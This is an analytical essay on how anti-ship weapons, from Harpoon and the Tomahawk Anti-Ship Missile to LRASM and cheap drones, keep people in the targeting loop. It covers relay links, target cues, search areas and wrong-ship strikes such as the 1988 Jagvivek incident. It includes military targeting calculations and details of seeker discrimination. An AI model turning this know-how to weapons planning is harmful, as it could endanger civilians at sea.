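The LUCAS attack drones that US forces used over Iran in 2026 show how cheaply a force can reduce the risk that a whole mesh loses contact with its operators. If two drones in a group of 20 carry satellite terminals and each has a 30% chance of being lost, the group loses contact 9% of the time. With four terminals, the figure falls below 1%. At the reported price, the two extra terminals add about 7% to the cost of the group. These odds apply only if the losses are independent, which is a fair assumption for gunfire but not for a jammer that blocks all the terminals at once.

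The Pentagon has also tried to buy the networking separately from the drones. In November 2024 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, announced two software efforts for the cheap drones it wanted for the Pacific. One was to keep messages moving over whatever channels still worked, and the other was to coordinate large groups of uncrewed vehicles. CODE had combined similar functions five years earlier.

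Ukrainian crews have improvised their relays. They have used repeaters on rooftops, and larger winged drones that carry FPV drones towards the front and then relay the pilot's signals to them. These relays mainly keep the pilot's live video going. The distances are tens of kilometres, so one relay is often enough.

### Approving a target from one photograph

Over longer distances, a link may be able to send a single photograph but not live video. At 10,000 bits per second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds. A 200-bit reply, enough for a target number, a yes or no and a security code, takes 0.02 seconds.

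In principle, a link this slow can withstand about 200 times as much jamming as a modest video feed sent at the same power, so a jammer would have to be 14 times closer to block it.

Approval by photograph suits slow weapons much better than fast ones. If the supervisor looks at the picture for 25 seconds, the whole exchange takes about 65 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots moves 500 m. The weapon's seeker can easily find the ship again in open water, but may confuse it with another in a crowded lane. A drone boat at 75 km/h covers 1.4 km while it waits, and a drone that can circle uses only fuel. A missile at 900 km/h covers 16 km, so it would have to photograph the ship from farther away than that to get an answer before it arrived, and by then it might already be inside the jamming around the fleet.

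It also helps a drone boat that meets jamming 20 km from its target, when little more than the ship's masts are in view. A scout drone at an altitude of 500 m can see the whole ship from 25 km away, outside the jamming. With a lens that covers 1° and an image 1,000 pixels wide, a 150 m ship spans about 340 pixels, or one pixel for every 45 cm. In clear air, that should be enough to tell a warship from a container ship. The supervisor approves the target, the scout sends the boat a description and a cue, and the boat then needs only terminal guidance to complete the attack.

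The person still relies on software for a lot. A program chose which ship to photograph and how to frame it, so a hospital ship just outside the frame won't appear. Sending a second, wider photograph would help, but it would take another 40 seconds.

### Too many relays, too many pictures

Nearly all of this depends on relays staying in the air or in orbit. If each of the six aircraft needed to link Guam to Taiwan has a 90% chance of surviving the attack, the whole chain has only a 53% chance. Putting two aircraft at every position raises that to 94%, but requires 12 in the air at once and perhaps 24 in all, since others will be refuelling or in transit. Flying at 18,000 m instead of 3,000 m cuts the chain to three positions, but aircraft that can stay that high for long are expensive and visible to radar from very far away.

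The relays also transmit for everyone else, so they are the first thing an enemy will detect. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests giving a similar job to uncrewed ships, which could run their radars and report what they find while crewed ships stay quiet. That is a sensible way to protect sailors, but it doesn't make the information any safer. Once the enemy sinks the uncrewed ship, the crewed ships have to do without its radar or switch on their own.

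If the relays survive, the supervisor may become the bottleneck. Suppose each of 20 drones finds something worth checking every ten minutes and sends a picture of it. That makes two pictures a minute, but a 10,000-bit-per-second link can carry only one and a half, so a backlog would build up. Cropping each picture to 10 kilobytes would solve that, but the supervisor, who takes 25 seconds to check each picture, would then be busy for 50 seconds of every minute. Because the pictures would arrive at irregular intervals, each would wait about a minute on average before the supervisor looked at it. With 25 drones, pictures would arrive faster than the supervisor could check them.

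A second supervisor would fix this and cost less than a better satellite. Without one, people under this pressure will probably look at each picture for less time, or approve a whole group of ships from one photograph. Approving a group can be reasonable if the ships are sailing together and all of them are warships, but it is a poor decision if the convoy includes hired ferries and fishing boats, as an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait might well do.

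## Moving ships and long flights: the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

Even if a person has chosen the right ship, it may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. The US Navy faced this problem in the 1970s when it developed the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly far beyond the view of the ship that launched it but had no communications link.

### A missile without a link

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, was a response to Soviet warships whose long-range missiles had begun to threaten American carriers in the Mediterranean. Holland writes in *Outlaw Shark* that development began in 1972 with a planned range of 140 miles. Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, extended this to over 300 nautical miles because the Soviet missiles could reach 250. (A nautical mile is 1.852 km.) The missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983,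 according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

A large warship's own sensors reached about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10, so the target's position had to come from elsewhere. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles in flight. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) explains that American submarine doctrine ruled this out because submarines relied on staying hidden. The Navy therefore gave up the link to keep its own radio silence, before any enemy could jam it.

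The crew gave the missile a cue, and it flew low towards the target's estimated position, navigating by measuring its own motion. Some distance from that position, it began to weave from side to side, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. A receiver listened for enemy radars before the missile's own radar locked on to a ship. The missile then flew just above the waves towards the ship and could turn to strike it from an unexpected side.

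Locke modelled the search on the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In the first flight, in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target, then searched for another 173 before finding it 240 miles from the launch point. Searching on this scale takes a lot of fuel. Naval Gazing puts the missile's effective range at about 250 nautical miles, though it could fly 450 in total.

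### The area of uncertainty

A target keeps moving after somebody reports its position. If its top speed is u, the cue is already a hours old at launch, and the weapon flies a distance d at speed v, then on arrival the ship may be anywhere within a circle of radius

r = r₀ + u(a + d/v)

where r₀ is the error in the reported position. The circle is the area of uncertainty, and its size is πr².

Suppose the cue is exact and new, so that r₀ and a are both zero. A missile that flies 250 nautical miles at 480 knots takes 0.52 hours, or about 31 minutes. A 30-knot ship can travel 15.6 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 767 square nautical miles. A propeller drone flying the same distance at 100 knots takes two and a half hours, which increases the radius to 75 nautical miles and the area to about 17,700 square nautical miles. The drone's flight takes 4.8 times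 as long, but the area is 23 times as large because it grows with the square of the flight time.

| Weapon and its latest cue | Age of cue on arrival | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, new cue at launch | 31 min | 15.6 | 767 |
| Missile, cue 6 min old at launch | 37 min | 18.6 | 1,090 |
| Missile, cue 20 min old at launch | 51 min | 25.6 | 2,060 |
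| Missile, cue 1 hour old at launch | 91 min | 45.6 | 6,540 |
| Missile, new update with 50 nautical miles to go | 6 min | 3.1 | 31 |
| Drone, new cue at launch | 150 min | 75 | 17,700 |
| Drone, new update with 50 nautical miles to go | 30 min | 15 | 707 |

These are worst cases, in which the ship may head in any direction at full speed. If it holds its course, and the cue is accurate to within 5° in course and 2 knots in speed, a missile launched on a new cue has to search an area only about 3 nautical miles long and 2 wide. The worst-case search area for a transport limited to 15 knots is a quarter of that for a 30-knot warship. An invasion fleet also has to reach its beaches, so its course is easier to guess than that of a destroyer trying to escape.

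The weapon also has to search the area faster than the area grows. If its seeker covers a strip 20 nautical miles wide and it never covers the same water twice, the missile searches 9,600 square nautical miles an hour. With a new cue, it can cover the whole circle in about 7 minutes, allowing for the ship's movement during the search. With a cue 6 minutes old, it needs about 12 minutes and 95 nautical miles of extra flying, which the TASM's fuel allowed. With a cue 20 minutes old, the circle grows slightly too fast for the missile ever to cover all of it. A better seeker would allow an older cue, but the drone searches only 2,000 square nautical miles an hour, while its circle grows by about 14,000.

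### Outlaw Shark

The Navy therefore needed up-to-date information on where target ships were. In 1972 it had tried sending satellite intelligence to an aircraft carrier in a project called Outlaw Hawk. Hess and Holland explain in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that some messages never arrived, and others stayed with intelligence staff because the ship's operators weren't cleared to see them. The rest came so late that they were useful only for studying the exercise afterwards. In 1976 Congress gave the Navy a year to produce a plan for targeting the TASM or risk losing the missile's funding.

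The Outlaw Shark experiment made such targeting look possible. A computer at a headquarters in Naples condensed intelligence reports meant for a carrier and relayed them to a submarine. A second computer on board combined them with the submarine's own position and contacts, and prepared a search pattern for the missile. The submarine received some reports only six minutes after the detection.

Six minutes was the best case. Hess and Holland write that in exercises through the 1970s and early 1980s, reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, and new ones came at most twice an hour. The sensors also missed some of the other ships near the target. Better computers helped operators turn scattered reports into tracks, but they couldn't show a ship that no sensor had reported. The Navy's surveillance satellites of the time detected electronic signals, so a ship that kept its radar and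 radios off could escape them.

### The wrong ship

An old cue makes the missile search more sea, which is worse when the crew doesn't know about other ships nearby and can't plan a path around them. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), Commander Cuccias asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, because nobody could see the target or tell whether friendly or neutral ships were nearby. He recalled that British warships fighting the *Bismarck* in 1941 had trained their guns on a US Coast Guard cutter, the *Northland*, and recognised it only at the last moment. Those warships had the cutter in sight, while a crew launching a TASM could not see its target.

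Checking the target would take a lot of effort under Cuccias's solution. In his scenario, the enemy was 1,000 miles away and its position was known only to within 100 miles. A drone would search by radar, then fly low to look at the most likely ships with a camera. Two Harrier jets would take turns receiving its data from outside the range of enemy missiles. The fleet would launch a Tomahawk, modified to receive guidance in flight, only after this search. The operation took about nine hours, and Cuccias admitted that it would fail in very bad weather or with 100 ships in the search area.

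A simulation in the 1980s gave commanders good reason to worry. Naval Gazing, drawing on the naval historian Norman Friedman, reports that of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and 61 hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target, but only 12% did. These rates can't be applied to a real war without knowing how much shipping traffic was simulated and how old the targeting cues were. But they show that a missile that finds ships fairly well can still be poor at picking out the intended target.

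The missile's radar receiver was supposed to help by detecting radars typical of the intended target, but that worked only if the target was transmitting. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver was built to detect a radar on the Soviet *Moskva*-class helicopter carriers, of which there were only two. If so, it would have been little help against most of the Soviet fleet.

The Navy eventually solved much of the cue problem with an improved satellite system that delivered reports on friendly, hostile, neutral and unidentified ships within seconds. But Hess and Holland write that by the time the fleet had a full set of receivers, Soviet warships were making far fewer distant deployments and the Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to attack targets on land. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* dates the TASM's withdrawal to 1994. Doubts about the missile hastened its withdrawal,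 but the Navy also no longer faced the missile's main intended target, the Soviet fleet.

### What one update can do

Even a perfect cue at launch starts to go out of date immediately, and the TASM could not receive a new one in flight. As the table shows, an update with 50 nautical miles to go would have cut the missile's area of uncertainty by 96%, from 767 square nautical miles to 31. The same update cuts the drone's area from 17,700 square nautical miles to 707, slightly less than the missile's area without one.

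The update is another 76-bit cue, which even the Navy's old teletype broadcast, at 75 bits per second, could have sent in about a second. But somebody still has to see the ship. If the update is 20 minutes old when the missile has 50 nautical miles to go, the ship could be anywhere in an area of about 540 square nautical miles by the time the missile arrives, compared with 31 for a fresh update. The update also has to arrive while the weapon has enough fuel to reach the new position, which is a tighter limit for a drone only three times as fast as the ship it is chasing.

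A larger area also raises the risk of hitting the wrong ship. At a hypothetical density of one ship per 100 square nautical miles, the missile with only its launch cue has about eight ships in its area, and the drone has about 177. With the late update, the drone has about seven, and the missile usually has none except its target.

A slow, cheap weapon therefore needs more updates or more freedom to search than a fast one. Buying the updates may cost less than buying the speed. At the reported prices, a LUCAS attack drone with a satellite terminal costs about $60,000, while the equipment that lets a Tomahawk find moving ships adds about $2.6 million to the cost of each missile. That would pay for more than 40 of these drones, though they would be much easier to shoot down and their satellite link might not survive.

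### The Maritime Strike Tomahawk

The Navy spent years trying to restore the Tomahawk's ability to attack ships. It planned a version with an imaging seeker for both ships and land targets, but cancelled it in 1996 because of the cost. The cheaper Block IV entered service in 2004. Operators could redirect it to a new target by satellite link, but it had no seeker for finding ships.

In January 2015 the Navy tested whether a Tomahawk could hit a moving ship using only its data link. According to Shephard Media's *Tomahawk's moving target capability tested*, the destroyer *Kidd* launched a Block IV missile on a planned mission, and a surveillance aircraft sent fresh target data through a control centre in California to guide it to a moving ship. Unlike the TASM, which had a seeker but no link, this missile had no seeker and could hit a moving ship only while the aircraft could see the ship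 and the updates kept arriving.

The new Maritime Strike Tomahawk, also called Block Va, has a two-way data link, a radio-frequency seeker and an infrared imaging seeker, according to Janes. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* (2026) explains that outside sensors or the missile's own seeker guide it in mid-flight, and it then homes in on a ship within a defined area of uncertainty.

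The link matters more for this missile than it would have for the TASM because this missile flies much farther. Army Recognition gives its range as about 1,600 km, or 864 nautical miles. Flying that far at 480 knots takes 1.8 hours, in which a 30-knot ship can move 54 nautical miles. The area of uncertainty is then about 9,200 square nautical miles, more than half the drone's. A new update when the missile is 50 nautical miles from the target cuts that area to 31 square nautical miles, the same as before. The Navy is replacing the missile's satellite terminal with a new radio and adding a jam-resistant GPS receiver, according to HigherGov's *Tomahawk Mods*.

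The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* (2023) reports that the missile's initial operational capability, the point at which the Navy considers a weapon ready for regular use, slipped from December 2024 to September 2027. The contractor had trouble making the active and passive sensors work with the missile's processor. The Navy accepted an earlier, limited capability on surface ships in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, and has authorised buying 837 seekers through fiscal year 2028, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*.

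The missile may already have been used in combat. On 28 February 2026 the destroyer *Spruance* fired at least one Tomahawk at Iran that was painted black instead of the usual grey, and Janes judged that it was probably the new anti-ship version. *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Reemerges As Navy Marks 10,000th Delivery* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 4 December that the meaning of the black paint was still unconfirmed and that it was unclear how many anti-ship missiles the Navy had received. Even if Janes is right, the photographs don't show whether the missile hit a moving ship. The best public evidence about its performance is an older report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, which found that the Navy had run no operational tests of the anti-ship version in fiscal year 2024 and that there was too little data to judge whether it worked.

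### Finding the chosen ship or attacking any ship

A target ship can move during a missile's long flight, which is a good reason to give the missile a seeker that can find that ship again. It is a much weaker reason to let the missile attack any suitable ship, because the delay doesn't change which ship the commander wanted to hit or make other ships in the area legitimate targets. A late update reduces how much the missile has to search, and the seeker can then identify the chosen ship. UNITED24 Media quotes Pentagon descriptions of the new seeker as able to "distinguish targets" autonomously, an ability that could serve either purpose.

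A commander may not care which ship in an enemy formation the missile hits. If the commander had chosen the whole enemy group as the target in the 1980s simulation, 70 of the 139 missiles would have hit a chosen target instead of 17. Under US policy, a missile aimed at a chosen group could still count as semi-autonomous. But choosing a group would not protect the eight neutral ships, and it requires the commander to know that the group contains only enemy ships.

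Slow drones without updates are the hardest case. Launching them closer to the enemy helps a great deal. A 100-knot drone launched from 50 nautical miles away has to search 707 square nautical miles, which is manageable. Defenders on Taiwan could launch from that close, but forces on Guam could not. A drone from Guam would need more than 14 hours to reach the Taiwan Strait, enough time for a 15-knot transport to cross, spend five hours unloading and sail back. If the drone can't receive updates, knowing where a particular transport was at launch is nearly useless. Its operators would have to use a faster weapon, choose a stationary target, or let the drone attack ships it happens to meet, as one proposal for the waters off Taiwan would do.

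## Choosing the right ship without a link: from Harpoon to LRASM

A missile that gets no updates in flight may find several ships in the area where its target could be, and it must pick out the intended one. The US Navy's Harpoon missile does this mainly by the ship's location. The newer Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) also compares each ship's radar signals and heat image with stored descriptions. People still disagree about whether that amounts to choosing its own target.

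### Harpoon and its radar switch-on

Harpoon entered service in 1977, and CSIS counts 32 countries that have bought versions of it. It flies at about 290 m per second and has a range of about 140 km when launched from a ship. The reference page *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* describes two ways to launch it.

If the crew knows the target's range and bearing, the missile flies towards the expected position with its radar off and switches it on at a set distance from that point. If the crew knows only the bearing, the missile heads that way with its radar on from the start, scanning 45° to either side. In both cases it locks on to a ship the radar finds.

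The crew can set the radar to switch on early or late. Switching it on late gives the enemy less chance to fool it, but the crew has to know the target's position more precisely. It also keeps ships elsewhere out of the radar's view, which makes it a crude way to select a target.

The table gives an invented example. It assumes that the radar covers 20 km ahead of the missile on a bearing-only flight. On other flights, the radar covers the distance from the missile to the target's expected position and the same distance beyond it. Other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square nautical miles (343 km²), as in the Tomahawk example.

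| Launch | Sea searched (km²) | Other ships there, on average | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing only, over the full 140 km | about 4,000 | 12 | almost zero |
| Radar on 10 km before the expected position | 314 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Radar on 5 km before the expected position | 79 | 0.2 | 80% |

Halving the switch-on distance doubles the chance that the target is alone in view. But a radar that switches on at 5 km misses a ship that has moved more than about 5 km to the side. A 30-knot ship can move that far in five and a half minutes, the time Harpoon takes to fly about 94 km. The latest switch-on setting is therefore a poor choice for a long shot at a fast ship, or for any shot on an old cue.

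An early Harpoon that finds no target destroys itself. A later version, Block 1G, can fly a cloverleaf pattern and keep searching until its fuel runs out. This gives it a second chance to hit the target, but it could also hit other ships nearby. The Navy later added a two-way data link and an abort option in Block II+, which reached its fighters in 2017.

Defense Media Network's *LRASM* says that more than once during the Cold War, anti-ship missiles missed their targets or followed decoys and then hit other vessels. It attributes this to radar-only seekers, which can detect a ship without recognising it. In 1988, a Harpoon hit a merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*.

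### How LRASM looks for its target

DARPA and the Navy's research office started LRASM to build an anti-ship missile that would depend less on reconnaissance aircraft, communications links and GPS. Fighters and B-1 bombers launch it. The fullest public account of how it works comes from a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin. Scharre (2018) describes the video step by step in *Army of None*.

The attack starts when a satellite roughly locates a group of enemy ships. A sailor on a US destroyer launches two missiles at a cruiser in the group, and a fighter launches a third at an enemy destroyer. Scharre gives LRASM's range as up to 500 nautical miles. If it flies that far at 480 knots with no update, a 30-knot target could be anywhere in an area of about 3,070 square nautical miles, four times the area for the old Tomahawk's 250-mile flight.

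The missiles then lose both communications and GPS. They continue from one planned waypoint to the next, and twice they detour around air defences that nobody knew about at launch. This is only navigation, but a detour of 50 nautical miles gives the target another six minutes, in which it can travel 3 nautical miles.

As LRASMs approach, they detect radar signals with a radio-frequency sensor that doesn't transmit, so unlike Harpoon's radar it doesn't warn the target. Different radars use different frequencies and pulse patterns, which can suggest what kind of ship is carrying them. A single missile can estimate a ship's position by taking bearings from two points on its route, but only roughly. At 50 km, two bearings taken 10 km apart with errors of 1° leave the distance uncertain by about 6 km.

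In the video, one missile detects five objects, shrinks the area of uncertainty until it contains three, and selects one with the message "Criteria match". Lockheed doesn't explain how the missile shrinks the area. Detecting radar signals would help the missile less if the cruiser had switched off its radar, or if another ship of the same class was sailing beside it.

An infrared seeker then compares the ship's heat image with stored ones. The Navy had already fielded a similar method in 2002 on a version of SLAM-ER, a land-attack missile derived from Harpoon. That missile selected its target by comparing the seeker's picture with a reference image, although an operator could take over at any time. Ships are harder to match because their outline changes with the viewing angle. A 150 m warship seen from 30° off its bow appears only about 75 m long, so LRASM needs either stored images from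 many angles or software that works from a three-dimensional model.

Finally, the missiles drop to just above the water, scan the ships once more and dive at a chosen point on the hull or superstructure.

Official descriptions agree with this outline but give less detail. NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys the missile, says in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that semi-autonomous guidance lets the missile find specific targets from less precise cues. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025) goes much further, saying that AI software steers the missile away from neutral shipping, that LRASM can find its own target, and that several missiles can share data and attack as a swarm. The Pentagon's public test reports describe no trial of these capabilities, though the claims may be true.

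### Infrared guidance alone

The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile (NSM), which the US Navy also uses, homes with an imaging infrared seeker and has no radar. It can therefore recognise a ship whose radar is off without giving itself away. But the seeker only works fairly close to the target, and fog and low cloud shorten its range further.

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, says the NSM gets its targeting data from other ships or aircraft and needs no help from its launcher after firing. Its shorter range makes it easier to work without that help. At 480 knots, a flight of 100 nautical miles takes 12.5 minutes, leaving an area of uncertainty of about 123 square nautical miles. At the same density as before, that area would contain about one other ship, compared with 31 for LRASM at full range.

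Three test flights in fiscal year 2021 suggested that the NSM could hit ships over the horizon, according to DOT&E, but the Navy has not fully established what the missile can do. DOT&E stopped overseeing the missile's operational testing in July 2025 and won't assess its effectiveness.

The YJ-83, a common missile on Chinese warships, homes by radar, as Harpoon does. China publishes no equivalent of DOT&E's reports, so outsiders can't say how well the YJ-83 tells ships apart.

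### The August 2013 test

The best-known evidence that LRASM can pick out a ship is the prototype's first free flight, off southern California on 27 August 2013. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) says a B-1 released the missile, which followed a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to autonomous guidance. The missile found a moving, uncrewed 260-foot (79 m) target ship and hit it with a dummy warhead.

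Defense Media Network reports that the test area held three such ships. Testers had stacked cargo containers on them to look like escort warships and fitted transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile detected all three by their signals, locked on to the intended ship with its infrared seeker, and struck within several feet of the planned point, just under a mock bridge.

Press accounts differed on whether the missile or the testers had chosen that ship. Markoff wrote in the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (2014) that the missile cut contact with its operators halfway and "decided which of three ships to attack". StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2013) called it a true autonomous hunter-killer that flew a search pattern until it found one of the three. But DARPA's programme manager, Artie Mabbett, told Defense Media Network that the missile had attacked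 only the ship the testers had told it to attack.

Mabbett was in a better position to know what the missile's instructions were. If he is right, people had already chosen the target, and the software worked out which of the three ships matched it. DARPA is partly to blame for the confusion, since it called the missile autonomous in its announcement.

The test is also weak evidence of how reliably LRASM recognises ships, because a missile that picked one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of hitting the right one.

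### Later trials and upgrades

| Date | Trial | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | Two single shots and one pair, from fighters | Partially successful, with two hardware failures |
| March 2024 | Four missiles at a moving target | Hits possible in benign conditions |
| July 2024 | One missile with a live warhead | Instruments failed to collect the data needed to judge the damage |
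| March 2025 | Seven missiles at a moving target | Classified |

The Navy and Air Force put LRASM into service before they had fully tested it. B-1 bombers had it in 2018 and Navy fighters in November 2019. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reported that the 2019 test flights were not held in realistic conditions. A year later, DOT&E reported multiple hardware and software failures in trials of this first version. The improved LRASM 1.1 entered service in November 2023, eight months before its dedicated operational testing began, according to DOT&E's report on 2024.

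The March 2025 trial was more demanding than the earlier ones, according to DOT&E, but a year later the office still didn't have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness. The Navy simulates harder conditions than it can create on a test range, but it has to check the simulations against live shots, which have mostly been easy. It is also unclear from the public reports whether other ships were near the targets. The Navy would learn a lot about the missile's reliability from seven hits on the only ship in view, but little about its ability to choose the right ship among several.

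The next version, LRASM C-3, is meant to have a longer range, a better library of enemy ships, and communications beyond the horizon. Lockheed's video already shows the missiles using satellites, so it may depict a more capable weapon than the one in service. The Navy planned an early operational capability for C-3 by September 2026. The Pentagon apparently wants a link even for missiles that can recognize ships well on their own.

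LRASM production is growing. In June 2025 the Air Force announced a $45.9 million order that included converting ten missiles to the C-3 configuration, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. In November 2026 BAE said it had delivered all the radio-frequency sensors for the eighth production lot and had a contract to supply more through 2028, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (2026).

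BAE also said that it had improved the sensor through software alone. Software updates are an inexpensive way to keep up with new enemy radars, but a change that helps the missile recognise one ship could make it confuse two others. Earlier test results may not apply to the new software, and nobody could see the difference by inspecting the missile.

### How often would it choose the wrong ship?

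No public source gives the rate at which LRASM picks the wrong ship when warships, tankers, ferries and fishing boats share the same water. Even ten realistic trials without a wrong choice would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

The number of ships matters as much as the quality of the software. In a hypothetical example, the software recognises the chosen ship 95% of the time and mistakes any given other ship for it 2% of the time. The missile checks the ships in random order and attacks the first match.

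| Ships in the area | Hits the chosen ship | Hits another ship | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen ship and 5 others | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Chosen ship and 20 others | 78% | 18% | 3% |
| 20 others, after the chosen ship has left | 0% | 33% | 67% |

An old cue is dangerous even when the missile has good recognition software, because it may be searching for a ship that is no longer there.

Designers can make the software stricter by raising the threshold for a match. Suppose this cuts false matches to 0.5% per ship but also cuts recognition of the right ship to 80%. With 20 other ships present, wrong hits fall from 18% to 6%, while correct hits fall only from 78% to 76%. The main drawback is that 18% of the missiles attack nothing, which a navy short of missiles might not accept. The public doesn't know what threshold the US Navy has chosen, or whether crews can change it.

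Real errors would probably cluster. If the software misclassifies one ferry as a landing ship, it may well misclassify every ferry of that design, and firing more missiles would repeat the error.

### Is LRASM an autonomous weapon?

Lockheed used to describe LRASM as autonomous, and the phrase "cruises autonomously" still appears in a datasheet on Army Recognition. Scharre found that the company replaced "autonomous" with "semiautonomous" in several places after Markoff's article appeared, and later dropped both words. Presumably the missile worked the same way throughout. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit* refers to "pre-determined targets", while BAE Systems' *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor* describes the guidance as semi-autonomous, as the Navy does.

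Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on such weapons, agrees with the Navy. He argues that the important moment in Lockheed's video is the launch, when people send the missiles against a particular cruiser and destroyer they have already identified. Each missile then works alone, but only to find the ship it was sent to destroy. He accepts that the missile would be autonomous if "predefined target" meant only a general class, such as enemy ships, and the missile could hunt for any of them.

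Gubrud (2015), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks this gives too much weight to the order and too little to what happens after it. When the missile meets an unknown ship, it scores the ship's signals against a database and attacks if the score is high enough. The threshold can't require certainty, or the missile would never attack anything. Weather, viewing angle and enemy deception all affect the score, so he thinks the machine is making a decision even if a person named the target. He would call any weapon autonomous once it needs no further human action to complete an attack, and he would ban LRASM.

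Under Gubrud's definition, many older homing missiles are autonomous too. Scharre and his colleague Michael Horowitz pointed out that a German Second World War torpedo homed on propeller noise, and that counting such weapons would make the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the fuss is about the future, and that a treaty could exempt older weapons. But exempting Harpoon while banning LRASM would allow the missile that is worse at telling a warship from a tanker. In Politico (2014), Scharre and Horowitz warned that campaigners risked banning weapons that had greatly reduced civilian casualties.

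That objection is good but incomplete, because LRASM also flies several times as far as a ship-launched Harpoon and may have to sort through many more ships. Better recognition could make each choice safer, but the longer range gives the missile more chances to choose wrongly. Gubrud is also right that it doesn't help a neutral crew the missile hits that somebody had selected a different ship.

Scharre has the better case on the narrower question of who selects the target, at least for the launch in the video, because failing to recognise the chosen ship is different from having permission to attack another. But who selects the target depends on the order given at launch as well as on the missile. Defense Media Network says that LRASM can hit specific types of ship and "potentially" individual ones. If it can recognise only the type, and two destroyers of that type are in its search area,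 the software has to pick one. The missile could still count as semi-autonomous if the crew had selected both ships as a group. But if the crew had only a description and no particular ships in mind, the same missile would be selecting its own target.

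## Merchant, fishing and militia vessels: the missile that hit the Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988 a US Navy Harpoon missile hit an Indian merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*, off Hawaii and killed one of its crew. The missile was on a practice flight and carried no explosive. A person had picked its target and no enemy was jamming anything, but the missile found the *Jagvivek* first.

### The accident

The aircraft carrier *Constellation* was exercising on its way to the western Pacific when one of its F/A-18 fighters launched the Harpoon at a hulk, an old ship serving as a target. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* reports that both the hulk and the freighter *Jagvivek* were beyond visual range at launch. The missile hit the freighter's superstructure near the radio room, killing a 36-year-old man.

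The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters. Four days earlier, it had issued a notice that the missile range, which covers several thousand square miles of ocean, would be in use. The ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said staff at the range had given him a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the missile hit, had told him he was clear. Both accounts could be true if they told him this before he had left the restricted waters.

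A Navy spokesman said it was standard practice to search the area for ships before firing. A Harpoon flying at 684 mph covers its full 65-mile range in under six minutes, and a freighter at 15 knots moves about 1.4 nautical miles in that time. The *Jagvivek* was therefore almost certainly close to the missile's path at launch, and either the search missed it or the report of it didn't reach the pilot.

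In a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), the Navy said it had fired the missile close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker to home in on the freighter instead of the hulk. Harpoon's radar couldn't distinguish between the two, and the missile had no data link, so nobody could have called it off. The Navy opened an inquiry, and the State Department telephoned the Indian embassy to apologise.

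Other missiles have since found and hit the wrong ship in similar accidents. In 2016 a Taiwanese patrol ship launched a Hsiung Feng III missile by mistake during an inspection. The missile flew about 75 km and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing one person. In 2020 an Iranian frigate's missile hit the support vessel *Konarak* during an exercise and killed 19 sailors.

### Traffic around Taiwan

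The Navy had closed the waters off Hawaii to shipping, which would be hard to do around Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is a major route for about half of the world's container ships, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Says China Sometimes Stages Mock Attacks in Strait* (2025). CSIS's *Troubled Straits* estimates that 33% of China's imports and 16% of its exports passed through the strait in 2024. Many merchant ships would leave if a war began, but fishing boats might not, and China could send more of them.

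On 25 December 2025, about 2,000 Chinese fishing boats gathered some 300 km northeast of Taiwan in two parallel lines, each about 400 km long and shaped like an upside-down L. They stayed for about 30 hours in near gale-force winds. CP24's *Thousands of Chinese boats mass at sea, raising questions* (2026), an AFP report, describes further gatherings of about 1,000 boats in January and 1,200 in March. Some of the experts AFP interviewed thought China must be testing its ability to assemble boats it could use in a blockade, an invasion or a crisis with Japan. David Kroodsma of Global Fishing Watch suggested instead that the boats had lined up along the edge of an area where they weren't allowed to fish.

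Either way, a missile would have trouble picking out its target among so many boats. Two thousand boats along 800 km of line is 2.5 per km. In the earlier Harpoon example, a radar that switched on 10 km before the target's expected position had an average of 0.9 other ships in view. If that position were on one of these lines, the radar would have about 50 in view.

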